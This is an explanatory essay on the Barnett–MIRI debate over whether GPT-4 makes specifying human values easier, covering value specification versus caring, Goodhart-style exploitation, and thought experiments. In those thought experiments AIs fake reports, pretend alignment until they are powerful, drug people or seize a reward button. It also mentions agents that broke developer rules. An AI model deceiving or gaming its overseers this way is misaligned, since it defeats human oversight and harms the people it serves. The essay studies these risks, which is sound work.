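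It would help if people who warn about AI gave a probability with each warning. If they say there is a 2% chance that a new model is dangerous, others can decide what to do based on what they stand to lose by acting or not acting. Without a number, they have to guess how worried the forecaster is. Others could also score a person's or movement's forecasts together, instead of denouncing every warning that came to nothing. Alarmists could then no longer escape blame by saying they had only claimed a small chance, because someone who kept saying 40% would soon have a bad score if the dangers didn't appear.

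Scoring forecasters works slowly when the probabilities are small. If two forecasters start with equal credibility, and one gives each model a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe while the other gives it 0.1%, it would take about 120 safe releases to make the second ten times as credible as the first. People will have to decide which to believe long before then, so in practice they will have to judge forecasters on questions that resolve more often, such as what the next model will be able to do or how often AI agents will break out of their test environments.

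## Did GPT-4 show that specifying human values is easier than claimed?

Long before GPT-4, MIRI's researchers wrote about how hard it is to tell a machine what people want. A model far too weak to be dangerous can still provide evidence about this. In October 2023, Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, posted *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* on LessWrong, a forum where MIRI's researchers had made much of their case. Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 had made one part of the alignment problem look easier than MIRI had claimed. He thought that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should therefore become somewhat more optimistic.

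Barnett was trying to break a deadlock between MIRI and its critics. Critics would say that Yudkowsky had expected AI to lack common sense about human wishes, and that GPT-4 plainly had it. MIRI's researchers would answer that they had always expected AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. Barnett thought this exchange left out a problem MIRI had worked on for years.

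### Understanding, specifying and caring

Suppose an AI plans by predicting what each action would lead to and scoring the results. If P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* after action *a*, and *U*(*o*) is the score of that outcome, the AI picks the action that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

Human values can enter this calculation in three ways.

| Problem | What would solve it | Barnett's view of GPT-4 |
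|---|---|---|
| Understanding values | The AI's predictions, P, cover what people would approve of | It understands them, and MIRI never expected otherwise of advanced AI |
| Specifying values | People have a function *U* that scores outcomes roughly as they would, and can use it | It nearly provides such a function |
| Caring about values | The AI really does choose its actions by that *U* | No claim |

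An AI might understand values without giving people a usable specification of them. It could know that its owner would hate a plan, but lie about the plan or say nothing. People could also have an excellent specification and still build an AI that pursues something else. Many researchers call specifying values "outer alignment" and getting an AI to care about them "inner alignment", though their definitions vary.

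Barnett's claim is about specification. He argues that anyone can ask GPT-4 which outcomes are good or bad and get answers almost as accurate as an average person's. He does not argue that GPT-4 cares about human values. He opens the post by denying that MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values, and asks readers who remember only one thing to remember that. He later admitted in the comments that he had added the paragraph distinguishing specification from understanding after publishing the post, but said the earlier version had already contrasted GPT-4's open answers with knowledge that people can't access.

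In the comments, Barnett also agreed with a rough plan for using such a function. Developers would describe the result of an AI's action to a successor of GPT-4, ask how good it was, and use the answer as a reward in training. He thought this general strategy had a better than even chance of working if developers also solved other problems, including getting the AI to care about what the reward stands for and checking work too advanced for people to judge.

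The function is explicit only in a limited sense, because people can see its answers but not the reasons for them. A programmer who writes *U* by hand can look for a missing term, whereas someone who uses GPT-4 as *U* has to find its mistakes by asking it questions.

### The burning building and the genie

The oldest text in the dispute, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagines a mindless device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. In its example, your elderly mother is in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and can't reach her. The Pump doesn't accept instructions in English, so you show it her photograph and set it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her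 neck.

Every fix leaves out something else you want. You want her alive, but also unburned and not traumatised. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but perhaps not the death of a convicted murderer. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A finite description could capture all these judgements, but it would be long. According to this thesis, known as the complexity of value, nobody can compress what humans want into a short, simple rule. The Pump understands nothing, so the story shows how much a wish must contain but not how much an AI could learn, as Yudkowsky stressed in a note he added in 2024.

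In 2013 Bensinger responded to the objection that a superintelligence would be clever enough to know what its makers meant. He agreed that it would know, but argued that knowing wouldn't make it care. In his account, programmers write a "seed" AI, which then improves itself until it is superintelligent. They have to choose the seed's goals while they still understand human values poorly, and the AI will keep those goals even after it is clever enough to see the mistake. Telling the seed to become friendly later doesn't help, because the programmers would first have to define "friendly" in code.

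Barnett reads this as a warning about an AI that follows its written goal too faithfully, which fits Bensinger's main argument. But the essay is also about an AI that doesn't care what its makers intended, and it doesn't care because they failed to write their values into its goals.

Bensinger also considered a way around the problem: programmers could build a seed AI that follows the real meaning of instructions, then tell it to satisfy their preferences. He warned that this might be extraordinarily difficult, and perhaps harder than writing in the preferences directly. Chatbots can now follow the real meaning of many instructions without being superintelligent, so the passage supports Barnett. But Bensinger added that an AI could understand a command perfectly and still have dangerous freedom in how it carried it out, and GPT-4 doesn't settle that.

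### The cancer cure and the broom

MIRI published its fullest treatment of the subject, *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), in January of that year. It was the last of six major reports on MIRI's research agenda, according to *New report* (2015). Soares imagines asking a superintelligence for a process that removes cancer cells without harming the patient. Nothing in that goal stops it from stealing resources, covering the countryside with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. Soares adds that a system could understand what its operators intended and still not act on it, just as humans understand evolution and still use contraceptives.

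Soares also discusses a 2001 proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard. Engineers would train a system to recognise happy faces, voices and gestures, then build an AI that acts to maximise this happiness. Soares expects such an AI to make vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. If the engineers insisted on real humans, the AI would drug people, and if they forbade drugs, it would stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. In each case the AI would be correctly following its goal, but that goal leaves out most of what people care about.

 

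Barnett describes a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, and answered with a fable about programmers who cause a disaster by giving an AI a faulty utility function (a formula for scoring outcomes). In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's goal left out other things he cared about.

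Soares also drew a diagram with two arrows and said that the critical work was mostly in getting both right. The first arrow stands for the process that learns what people value, which is roughly what this report calls specifying. The second stands for the connection between the resulting function and the part of the AI that chooses actions, which is roughly caring.

### The argument in premises

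Barnett's case comes down to two premises and two conclusions:

1. MIRI's researchers treated specifying human values as hard, and as a reason why alignment is hard.
2. GPT-4 can judge whether an outcome is good about as well as an average person.
3. Therefore specifying human values is easier than they thought.
4. Therefore they should lower their estimate of how hard alignment is as a whole.

### Did MIRI think specification was hard?

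The documents support Barnett here. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) name two major technical obstacles to alignment: specifying the right kind of objective function, and keeping an AI safe even when that function doesn't quite match what its designers intended. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein give "Value Specification" its own section in MIRI's research agenda. The section takes up about two pages, compared with five on designing reliable agents, so value specification was one of MIRI's main topics but not the largest.

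They thought it was nearly impossible to write the function by hand. In a passage of the agenda that Barnett quotes, MIRI compares this to writing a rule that picks out cats in images. Nobody can write such a rule, but a system can learn to recognise cats from examples, and MIRI proposed that an AI might learn values in the same way. GPT-4 learned about values from data, as MIRI had recommended. This doesn't show that values are simple. Barnett later said that their simplicity had never been his main point, and that what mattered was having a usable representation of them.

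MIRI didn't expect learning human values to be easy either. Soares wrote that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human is no easy task". One of his safety concerns was that an AI might manipulate its operators into having preferences that are easier to satisfy. GPT-4's sensible answers to moral questions are evidence that extracting preferences is feasible, but much weaker evidence about whether it would be safe in an AI powerful enough to change the people it learns from.

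The distinction between understanding and caring is also older than GPT-4, so MIRI's researchers didn't invent it to explain the model away. In the LessWrong discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a commenter explained Yudkowsky's view that an AI programmed to make humans happy would put everyone on a dopamine drip. The AI would know that its programmers didn't want this, but would do it anyway because nobody had programmed it to care what they wanted. Barnett's point still stands, because the programmers in this example also chose a bad goal.

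The timing did surprise Yudkowsky and Bensinger. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." One reader takes this exchange to mean only that machines would be able to control the Earth's destiny soon after they could understand English. Even so, it suggests that Yudkowsky expected fluent machines to arrive late, leaving little time to use them in alignment research. Bensinger has acknowledged, in a remark Barnett quotes, that neither he nor Yudkowsky foresaw language skills as good as GPT-3's or GPT-4's so early.

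People outside MIRI also thought the problem was open. In December 2022, three months before OpenAI released GPT-4, a column in Quanta Magazine recalled an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which tried to guess what the user meant by a faulty instruction. The columnist described alignment as a modern version of the same problem and said solving it required understanding intelligence itself.

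### Was human-level judgement ever enough?

Barnett relies on the experience of talking to GPT-4 rather than citing test scores for its moral judgement. He also offered to bet that AI would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. For everyday cases, his view is hard to dispute. If someone asked GPT-4 whether blowing up a building is a good way to rescue the person inside, it would answer no.

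Barnett thinks it would be unreasonable, and inconsistent with what MIRI wrote, to object that MIRI always needed something better than human judgement. In the burning-building story, Yudkowsky wanted the wish to include the judgements that "you would make", which are an ordinary person's judgements. Barnett also cites *AGI Ruin*, in which Yudkowsky said that he wasn't asking for perfect alignment, only for an AI that probably wouldn't kill literally everyone. In the comments, Barnett added that Yudkowsky favours making humans more intelligent before anyone builds a superintelligence. Those humans wouldn't start with superhuman morals, so it would be odd to demand superhuman moral judgement from a machine.

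Other texts set a higher standard. Yudkowsky (2015) wrote in *The Value Loading Problem* that the most important issues in AI concern systems far smarter than humans. Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky explained his ideas about alignment, describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value "in all its glory". According to the passage, which Barnett quotes in a footnote, such a function would probably solve "the whole problem". GPT-4 falls well short of this, since it judges a description in words, and only about as well as a person.

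Another of Soares's examples shows why the gap between a description and the world matters. An operator asks an AI to hide a friend who is in danger. The AI can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend, spend the money this saves on the operator and report that all is well. An operator who trusts the report will prefer the second result. A model that scores an AI by the AI's own written reports could make the same mistake, however good its values.

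Accuracy on ordinary cases also doesn't guarantee accuracy when an AI searches for the highest score. Suppose a function scores almost every plan correctly, but one plan in a million is a disaster that it scores above every good plan. A tester who tries 1,000 random plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one of these errors. An AI that searches through ten million plans will find about ten, and it will choose one of them because they have the highest scores. MIRI called a version of this problem "edge instantiation", and Barnett lists it among the main difficulties MIRI foresaw.

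MIRI's standard required the function to contain ordinary human values and to remain accurate while something much smarter than a human searched for its highest scores. GPT-4 does well on the first requirement. Nobody had tested it on the second, and no existing AI could have provided the test. Barnett can fairly claim that specification became easier, but the premise about average human judgement doesn't show that anyone had solved the problem as MIRI posed it. He claims only that GPT-4 was probably on a path towards an adequate solution.

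### How much should the overall estimate fall?

Suppose alignment requires people to specify values well enough, with probability *s*, and then to get an AI to care about them, with probability *c*. The chance of success is *s* × *c*, so progress on either step should raise it.

Suppose a proponent put *s* at 50% and *c* at 10% before GPT-4, for an overall chance of success of 5%. If they raise *s* to 90% because of GPT-4, the overall chance rises to 9%. That nearly doubles the chance of success, but the chance of failure only falls from 95% to 91%. If they had already put *s* at 99%, raising it further could increase the overall chance from 9.9% to at most 10%.

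How much the proponent should revise their view therefore depends on how hard they thought specification was beforehand, which none of the older texts quantifies. This is why the two sides care so much about the history. Someone who thought specification was a serious obstacle should now be more hopeful but can still expect catastrophe, because Barnett's argument does not affect *c*. He says he isn't claiming that alignment is easy.

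### Barnett's restatement

A year later Barnett stood by the content of the post but admitted that his careless wording had led readers to misunderstand it in a way he should have foreseen. He also thought he had been wrong to argue within MIRI's framing of the problem. He then restated one of his main ideas in terms of what AI does.

Barnett said that around 2015, people on LessWrong commonly expected developers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would pursue exactly as written. The goal might be a utility function in code or an instruction in English, such as to make as many paperclips as possible. Either way, they expected the goal to be slightly wrong and the AI to follow it to a disastrous extreme. Barnett points out that language models usually do what their users mean and don't pursue ordinary requests ruthlessly.

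This version is easier to check, and it describes chatbots well. It is less certain to hold for agents, which work with less supervision. OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks in 2026, which is not what most users intend when they give an agent a task. Those attacks limit what anyone can conclude from a well-behaved chatbot. They don't support the broom example, though, because an agent can misbehave without following its instructions literally.

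Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind *AI 2027*, raised a different objection in a related exchange, pointing to a scenario the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014. In it, AI becomes safer as it becomes smarter, and people wrongly conclude that the trend will continue, until an AI becomes clever enough to turn on them. The AI may have been pretending all along, or it may have sincerely tried to please its makers until it discovered a more effective and horrifying way to do so. Someone who holds this view should expect to see helpful chatbots before AI reaches the danger threshold.

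Barnett replied that today's models are not pretending, and that they are already general enough to understand what an off-switch does without resisting its use. Kokotajlo answered that the models were barely agents, and that training them to pursue long-term goals might change this. But he also said that it was probably good news for alignment that AI had acquired broad knowledge before it could pursue goals well, and that he had become more hopeful partly for this reason. This was the kind of revision Barnett was asking for, though Kokotajlo still put the chance of doom above 50%.

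Whether GPT-4 is evidence against the older arguments also depends on which machines they covered. The Pump and the broom pursue a fixed goal as hard as they can, and GPT-4 doesn't work that way. If MIRI's argument applied to any general AI, GPT-4 is evidence against it. If it applied only to relentless maximisers, GPT-4 is no evidence either way, but proponents then need a separate reason to expect future AI to be like that.

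### Moving the hard part

Critics who say the danger threshold keeps moving usually mean that proponents raise the level of capability they consider dangerous. Barnett instead suggests that MIRI's researchers once gave two reasons why alignment was hard and, when one reason weakened, said the other had been the real problem all along. They could do this without moving the danger threshold.

His summary of MIRI's position, which he admits is a caricature, is that getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal is 99% of the problem and choosing the right goal is 1%. The passages he quotes from before 2018 don't divide the problem so unevenly. In the 2017 talk, Soares called both parts critical. But in MIRI's papers, "value learning" often meant giving an AI the right motives as well as finding out what people value, so a reader can't always tell which of the two an author considered hard.

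Proponents can legitimately change their emphasis if they say so. They can accept that GPT-4 made specifying human values look easier and still argue that getting an AI to care about those values is harder than critics think. If they say instead that specification never mattered much, they need to explain why MIRI listed it among the major obstacles. Barnett thinks MIRI's current arguments matter far more than any mistakes it made ten years ago, but he still wants people to acknowledge when the evidence has changed.

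### The household robot

In another LessWrong discussion, Barnett proposed a test of whether people would acknowledge such a change. He started from a 2019 post in which the researchers Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov considered a robot that does household chores. If its designers forget to tell it not to break things, it may smash a vase while cleaning, because it pursues only what they specified. Shah and Krasheninnikov said explicitly that they were not discussing how robots behave in unfamiliar situations.

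Barnett then asked readers to suppose that someone builds a good household robot between 2024 and 2029. It cleans a room as its owner wants, breaks no vases, respects basic moral norms and lets its owner shut it down. He thought it would be natural to conclude that a substantial part of the problem described in 2019 had been solved. But he predicted that many people on LessWrong would say they had never considered it the hard part.

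Some replies supported Barnett. Shah said that when he entered the field in 2017, he thought of alignment as constructing a utility function, which was clearly wrong in hindsight. He said he had probably worried about values being easy to misspecify until around mid-2019. Paul Christiano said he had long expected AI to be good at predicting what people would approve of well before it became dangerous, and that his main worries were deception and plans too complex for people to understand. But he shared some of Barnett's frustration, because he thought Yudkowsky hadn't really acknowledged how different 2023 looked from what his writing would have led readers to expect.

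Another participant found a 2018 comment warning that a method for aligning cleaning robots might not help with superintelligence, and that such research could even make matters worse. Barnett read this as a call for methods that keep working as AI becomes smarter, and considered it only weak evidence that people had dismissed the robot problem in advance. He agreed that some researchers deserved credit for seeing, before language models, that specifying values at a human level might be fairly easy. Proponents who think a well-behaved household robot would be no evidence about superintelligence can still say so before anyone builds one.

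## How did Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger answer?

All three answered Barnett in the comments on his post. They accepted that GPT-4 gives sensible answers to moral questions but didn't think this made alignment much easier. The argument resumed in 2024, when Yudkowsky added a note to his essay about the burning building.

### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky wrote that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thinks making an AI predict well is straightforward in theory, and the hard problem is shaping what it prefers. He said that when MIRI wrote about the complexity of human values, it always meant the complexity of what developers have to get into an AI's preferences, where more complexity means more can go wrong.

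A burglar, for example, may know which possessions a family would most hate to lose. A friend guarding the house could use this knowledge to protect those possessions, but the burglar uses it to choose what to steal, so teaching the burglar more about the family doesn't make their possessions safer.

Yudkowsky compared GPT-4's moral knowledge to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would need good bearings, but better bearings are no reason to expect that anyone can build one. The comparison assumes much of what Yudkowsky had to show, because physics rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has shown that developers can't give an AI good values. If giving an AI good values is only difficult, progress on a necessary part, such as moral knowledge, does improve the odds of success.

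Barnett replied that he had never accused MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand people. He guessed that Yudkowsky was answering an imagined critic who stood for everyone who had made that accusation. Another commenter tried to summarize the remaining dispute. In this version, Yudkowsky thinks human values are so complicated that an AI won't come to care about them by chance, while Barnett thinks developers can now refer to those values with a very short instruction, which is to ask GPT what is good. Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate, especially about his own view.

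A defender of MIRI replied that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is a short instruction too, and nobody thinks telephones solve part of alignment. Others pointed out that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context. Developers could build a language model into an AI and have it judge every decision with the facts available. That is an advantage over the telephone, provided the AI acts on the verdicts.

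A more technical objection was that a short description of human values isn't enough, because other goals may have shorter ones. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit (one yes-or-no answer) in a goal's description halves the chance that training produces it. If the developers' intended goal takes 30 bits to describe and a rival that earns the same training score takes 20, training is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to produce the rival. A better model of the world might shorten both descriptions by ten bits, which would leave the odds unchanged. So GPT-4 helps in this way only if it has shortened the description of human values by more than it has shortened those of the alternatives. Nobody has measured these lengths for a real AI, so the objection identifies a gap in Barnett's evidence but doesn't establish that training would produce the wrong goal.

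### What the world corrects

One reader asked why preferences should be so much harder to get right than predictions. Bensinger answered that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI with a false belief about steel will make bad predictions about bridges, and training will correct the belief. But an AI can predict a bridge's collapse just as well without caring whether anyone is standing on it.

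Bensinger added that developers have a shortcut for giving an AI accurate beliefs. They don't need to teach it every fact about the economy, because an AI with good reasoning habits and some basic knowledge can work out the rest. They have no such shortcut for making it want the economy to be in a particular state. They have to instil that preference directly, which gets harder as the preference gets more complicated.

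A critic replied that this depends on how developers train the AI. If half the training examples reward it for treating people well, training will correct bad conduct just as it corrects false beliefs. Bensinger agreed that current methods exert some pressure of this kind. But he asked readers to imagine developers who want an AI to fill the universe with diamonds, and listed several weaknesses:

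- An AI that really wants to calculate digits of pi might work out that its developers reward diamond-making, and earn the same score as an AI that wants diamonds.
- Getting better at one Atari game tends to make an AI better at others, but doesn't make it care more about diamonds.
- An AI that has learned half the goal, and likes carbon atoms, is under no extra pressure to learn the other half.
- Developers can't mark an AI down for destroying the world, because they would be dead.

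The critic was unconvinced, particularly about the half-learned goal. The critic argued that training gives finer feedback as an AI improves, so an AI that has learned never to lie will later be penalized for telling the truth to Nazis who are looking for someone. The critic also complained that MIRI talks about what AIs will tend to want as though the training method didn't matter.

Developers can penalise bad conduct, as the critic said. But a penalty depends on what an AI does in training, so it can't separate two AIs that behave identically there for different reasons. That supports Bensinger's claim that an AI with the wrong goal could pass. Anyone estimating the risk also needs to know how often training would produce such an AI, which this argument doesn't establish.

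### Goals that survive optimisation

Soares said he only partly understood Barnett's point. He offered several versions of it, and Barnett picked one as the closest to what he meant. In that version, Soares had expected that getting a machine to answer moral questions properly would take a lot of work, but it took little, so human values are more like "diamond", a concept that is easy to pick out, than like random noise. Soares said this would make only one part of alignment easier, choosing a good goal, which he put at less than 20% of the problem.

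Soares objected that answering moral questions is a different task from choosing a goal. GPT-4 may correctly answer what to do if Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Soares thinks the hard part is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", meaning goals that stay good when something very capable pursues them as far as it can. For instance, a hospital's patient survey may be a fair guide to the quality of care until managers are paid by the score and doctors start prescribing strong painkillers to please patients.

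Soares recalled an older example of Yudkowsky's, though he hadn't looked up the text. An AI is unsure whether its goal is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up to. To find out, it can build something that looks good to people but isn't, and see how they rate it. If they approve, it learns that the goal is their approval. An AI trained on GPT-4's verdicts could run the same experiment on GPT-4.

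Barnett thought Soares was underrating GPT-4, which recognises moral subtleties far beyond flat tyres. He argued that if ordinary people can single out goals worth optimising, GPT-4 nearly can too. Soares answered that ordinary people can't, at least not directly or in a form that developers could connect to a superintelligence. He said sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by having the AI work out what humanity would want. But he thought an AI that took its idea of the good from GPT's imitation of a human would probably do much worse than one that consulted a careful human, because small flaws in the imitation's philosophical reasoning would grow into large differences in what the AI finally did.

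He also said that learning values isn't that hard if this indirect approach works, and that most of the difficulty is in aiming an AI at anything at all. This puts him closer to Barnett on specification than his other replies suggest.

### How good must the judgement be?

A LessWrong user called Vaniver argued that "pretty good" moral judgement won't be enough, because the standard has to rise with an AI's power. GPT-4's judgement may be fine for advising one person, but small errors would matter far more in an AI that could reshape the world. Vaniver guessed that the three MIRI researchers would agree.

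Another commenter applied this to the burning building. A more capable AI might realise that it doesn't have to rescue your mother. It could tell you she is fine and fake a phone call from her, and a judge that sees only your reaction would approve.

Some readers found this unfair. They asked why MIRI had illustrated the danger with a machine that throws someone's mother out of a building, if the danger lies in superhuman AI that needs superhuman judgement. Barnett asked whether a very moral and intelligent person who gained godlike power would destroy the world despite the best intentions. Vaniver answered "probably yes", but wasn't sure how moral and intelligent someone would have to be to avoid it. A good neighbour isn't necessarily a good judge or general, and people have hardly thought about what would make a good ruler of everything.

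Bensinger didn't think the standard was the main disagreement. He would bet that a superintelligence that accepts correction takes much less to specify than one that behaves like a trustworthy human, and that one that does what humanity would want on reflection takes far more than either. He would be satisfied with an AI that built the equipment to scan and emulate human brains, then shut itself down, without thinking about anything outside one room. Such an AI wouldn't need to solve any new moral problem. But he thought even this goal would take a lot of information to specify, that training for competence works against accepting correction, and that nobody can safely produce realistic examples of a superintelligence declining to destroy the world.

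So Barnett's case against demanding superhuman morals answers Vaniver better than it answers Bensinger.

### A task for 2028

Barnett asked Soares to make a checkable prediction by naming a moral judgement that humans can make but AI models won't be able to make by, say, 2028. If specifying values was still deeply difficult in some way, he reasoned, Soares should be able to name a task where the difficulty would show.

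Soares at first declined the request, because he didn't dispute that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people and suspected that the request came from a misunderstanding. He later offered a test. Developers would train a model only on text from before 1990, or on text that excluded everything written by the alignment community and those close to it. They would then ask the model what superintelligent machines should do. Soares didn't expect the next models to come up with anything like Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

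This is a checkable prediction, but not the one Barnett asked for. Most humans would fail the test too. Soares said the test was only loosely related to the ability in question, and that even a model that passed might not be a solution to the alignment problem. He also spoke of "upcoming" models and didn't adopt the 2028 date.

In these exchanges, none of the three took up Barnett's offer to bet that AI would soon match human moral judgement. Bensinger instead asked what the benefit would be, since the world already has humans who can reason about morality that well. One commenter disagreed with the forecast, comparing moral judgement to self-driving cars, where engineers found it far easier to build a car that is right most of the time than one that reliably avoids mistakes.

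In late 2026 Barnett's deadline is still more than a year away. Soares's test is hard to run because frontier models learn from text that discusses these very proposals, so a model that answers well may just be remembering. A fair version needs a strong model trained on old text, which is much scarcer. Evidence of the deep, original thinking Soares was looking for is easier to find now than in 2023. The OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did original work by any ordinary standard. But nobody can check a proposal about what a superintelligence should do the way a computer can check a proof.

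### What they conceded

Bensinger made the clearest concession, which Barnett quotes in a footnote to *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Bensinger and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to acquire language ability before it could, for example, match humans in general science, and Bensinger called its early arrival "an update to some of our models of AI".

The order matters because of what one commenter called an old paradox. An AI has to understand human values before it can care about them. If only a very powerful AI can understand them, developers can't start teaching it to care until it is already able to kill them. GPT-4 understood a good deal about human values while it was still far too weak to be dangerous, so developers can now use that understanding as a training target. They may still produce an AI that only pretends to care, but they don't have to write human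 values in code first.

A commenter called gallabytes pressed this point, and suggested that developers could make an AI reason in written English so that people could follow its thoughts. Bensinger replied that MIRI was already interested in this idea, as its Visible Thoughts Project showed. He accepted that language models open up new research, but denied that they solve a major part of the problem. He was sure that Yudkowsky wouldn't have said so in 2008 either, even if he had been told that AI would be able to use language many years before superintelligence.

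Yudkowsky also conceded that it would be a small reason for optimism if language models ended up at the centre of advanced AI, because readable sentences might then play an essential part in its thinking. But he considered the success of deep learning a huge reason for pessimism, since nobody can see how such systems reach their answers. He added that developers should want to instil values such as accepting correction and having few side effects on the world, which models don't learn from human text because humans don't have those values. A critic answered that people write about both all the time. Such writing makes the values easier to specify, but it only describes them.

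In another remark that Barnett quotes, Soares agreed that one possible reason for pessimism doesn't apply to language models. The worry would be that humanity is completely foreign to an AI that grew from a simple program with little exposure to humans. But Soares didn't recall anyone making this argument. He remembered people saying that an AI could of course read Wikipedia and work out what humans value.

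Bensinger also said MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment. He explained that MIRI had used the enchanted broom to show that nobody could formally describe a powerful optimiser that fills a cauldron without doing serious harm. He said it was never a forecast about robots. Because the broom had confused people, he now leaned towards an example in which an AI has to make two strawberries that are identical down to the cells.

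One critic didn't accept this account of the broom. The critic argued that MIRI had repeatedly said nobody knew how to make a general AI do simple, limited tasks safely, and that GPT-4 is roughly a general AI that does many of them. Bensinger can reply that Soares's talk was about systems smart enough to foresee and resist their own shutdown. GPT-4 is a poor test of what such a system would do, but that also means MIRI's warning applied to fewer systems than listeners may have thought.

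### The note of May 2024

Yudkowsky complained in a note that people were misrepresenting the burning-building essay as proof that he had expected superintelligences to struggle to understand human values. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI and that the essay is about how much information it takes to describe what people want. The amount of information matters for AI because developers have to make a superintelligence want what people want, not because the superintelligence would fail to learn what that is.

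In a long comment that year, Yudkowsky guessed that the description might take tens of thousands of bits, and used 13,333 as a stand-in. He added that nothing in the essay rules out the possibility that getting them into an AI's preferences might be as easy as having people type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers. At one answer every ten seconds, that would take about 37 hours. On his own account, then, the essay doesn't show that alignment is hard, and anyone who cites it for that purpose needs a further argument about why typing in the answers wouldn't give the AI the intended preferences.

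Barnett wasn't sure that the note was aimed at him, but he answered it. He again denied ever holding the view it attacks, and said he didn't dispute the essay's narrow point. He disputed the larger argument that alignment is hard partly because human values are complicated. He argued that if developers have a function that reliably scores outcomes, the AI only has to care about the function's score instead of something complicated, and developers can point to the function in a line of code.

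Yudkowsky conceded that a perfect function of this kind might simplify some approaches to alignment. He thought those approaches would still fail, because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue a chosen goal. The function also has to exist physically, and if it consists of a person pressing a reward button, the AI may discover it can get the same reward by drugging the person or building a robot to take over the button. Barnett was more hopeful that developers could keep control of whatever judges the AI's work, because checking work is usually easier than doing it and simpler tools can help with the checking.

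A defender of Yudkowsky offered an analogy with lab-grown meat. If the cells needed 500 particular gene variants, a file listing them all would be little use unless someone could edit the cells. GPT-4 might be like that file. A critic replied that the analogy fits a world where nobody has any idea how to steer an AI's goals, and that researchers now have several plausible plans.

Another participant questioned the argument from complexity. If an AI's goal were chosen at random, even a simple goal that takes 20 bits to describe would come up only about once in a million tries. Developers would therefore need a way to steer the AI whether or not human values were complicated, and if they had a good one, complexity might hardly matter. This suggests that both sides put a lot of effort into a premise that has little bearing on the argument.

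Some readers thought the note misdescribed the essay. One called it implausible to deny that the essay is a parable about AI, and disliked the implication that so many literate people had misread it, both when it was new and later. This reader also argued that someone who reads an old essay now may know its contents better than an author relying on memory many years later. The text partly supports each side. Yudkowsky did choose a mindless device, and he wrote that a genie can safely grant wishes only if it shares the wisher's values, which is a point about motives. But he wrote about genies and wishes for people who were thinking about AI, and they had good reason to apply the essay to AI.

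The same reader defended the claim that human values are complex. In another old essay, Yudkowsky traced them to evolution, which would make them far less complicated than the human genome. GPT-4 is about 1,000 times the size of the genome, so it has ample room to represent human values. A tiny model that judged outcomes as well as people do would be more surprising.

Barnett suggested what he considered a charitable interpretation of Yudkowsky. Perhaps he had never expected AIs to misinterpret wishes until they reached some capability level far above GPT-4's. Barnett thought that this could save the theory from the evidence so far, but he wanted Yudkowsky to say where the level was. He asked whether either of two results would contradict the theory:

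- A model matches the top 1% of humans on long computer tasks, can pursue goals for several months, generally follows instructions as intended, and lets people shut it down or change it.
- AIs automate research across the economy, the resulting nanotechnology lets shops sell strawberries with identical cells, and everyone is still alive.

Neither had happened by late 2026. The best models could do tasks that take a person a working day or more, which is far short of pursuing a goal for months, and some agents had already broken their developers' rules. The questions are still useful because a clear answer would establish in advance which models count as evidence.

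### Two meanings of "human values"

One commenter who read the whole discussion concluded that people were using "human values" in two senses. Barnett and most of the others meant what people say when asked what they value or would do, which anyone can learn by asking GPT-4 or a stranger. MIRI meant what people would value after a long process of moral thinking that included new ideas and arguments. The commenter thought finding these values would take as much intellectual work as inventing new science, which was well beyond GPT-4. He or she also quoted a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky said that training on human-labelled examples couldn't solve the problem.

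This explains much of the confusion, but not all of it. Barnett replied that MIRI had also considered a more modest project, an AI that carries out one limited task safely. On Arbital, Yudkowsky had written that describing "cure cancer" without harmful side effects might be easier than describing everything people value, though still difficult. Barnett thought GPT-4 was substantial progress on this, because it follows the intended meaning of instructions and notices when they are ambiguous. Bensinger's brain-scanning AI would also carry out a limited task, so MIRI can't dismiss all of Barnett's evidence by saying that it meant "values" in a more ambitious sense.

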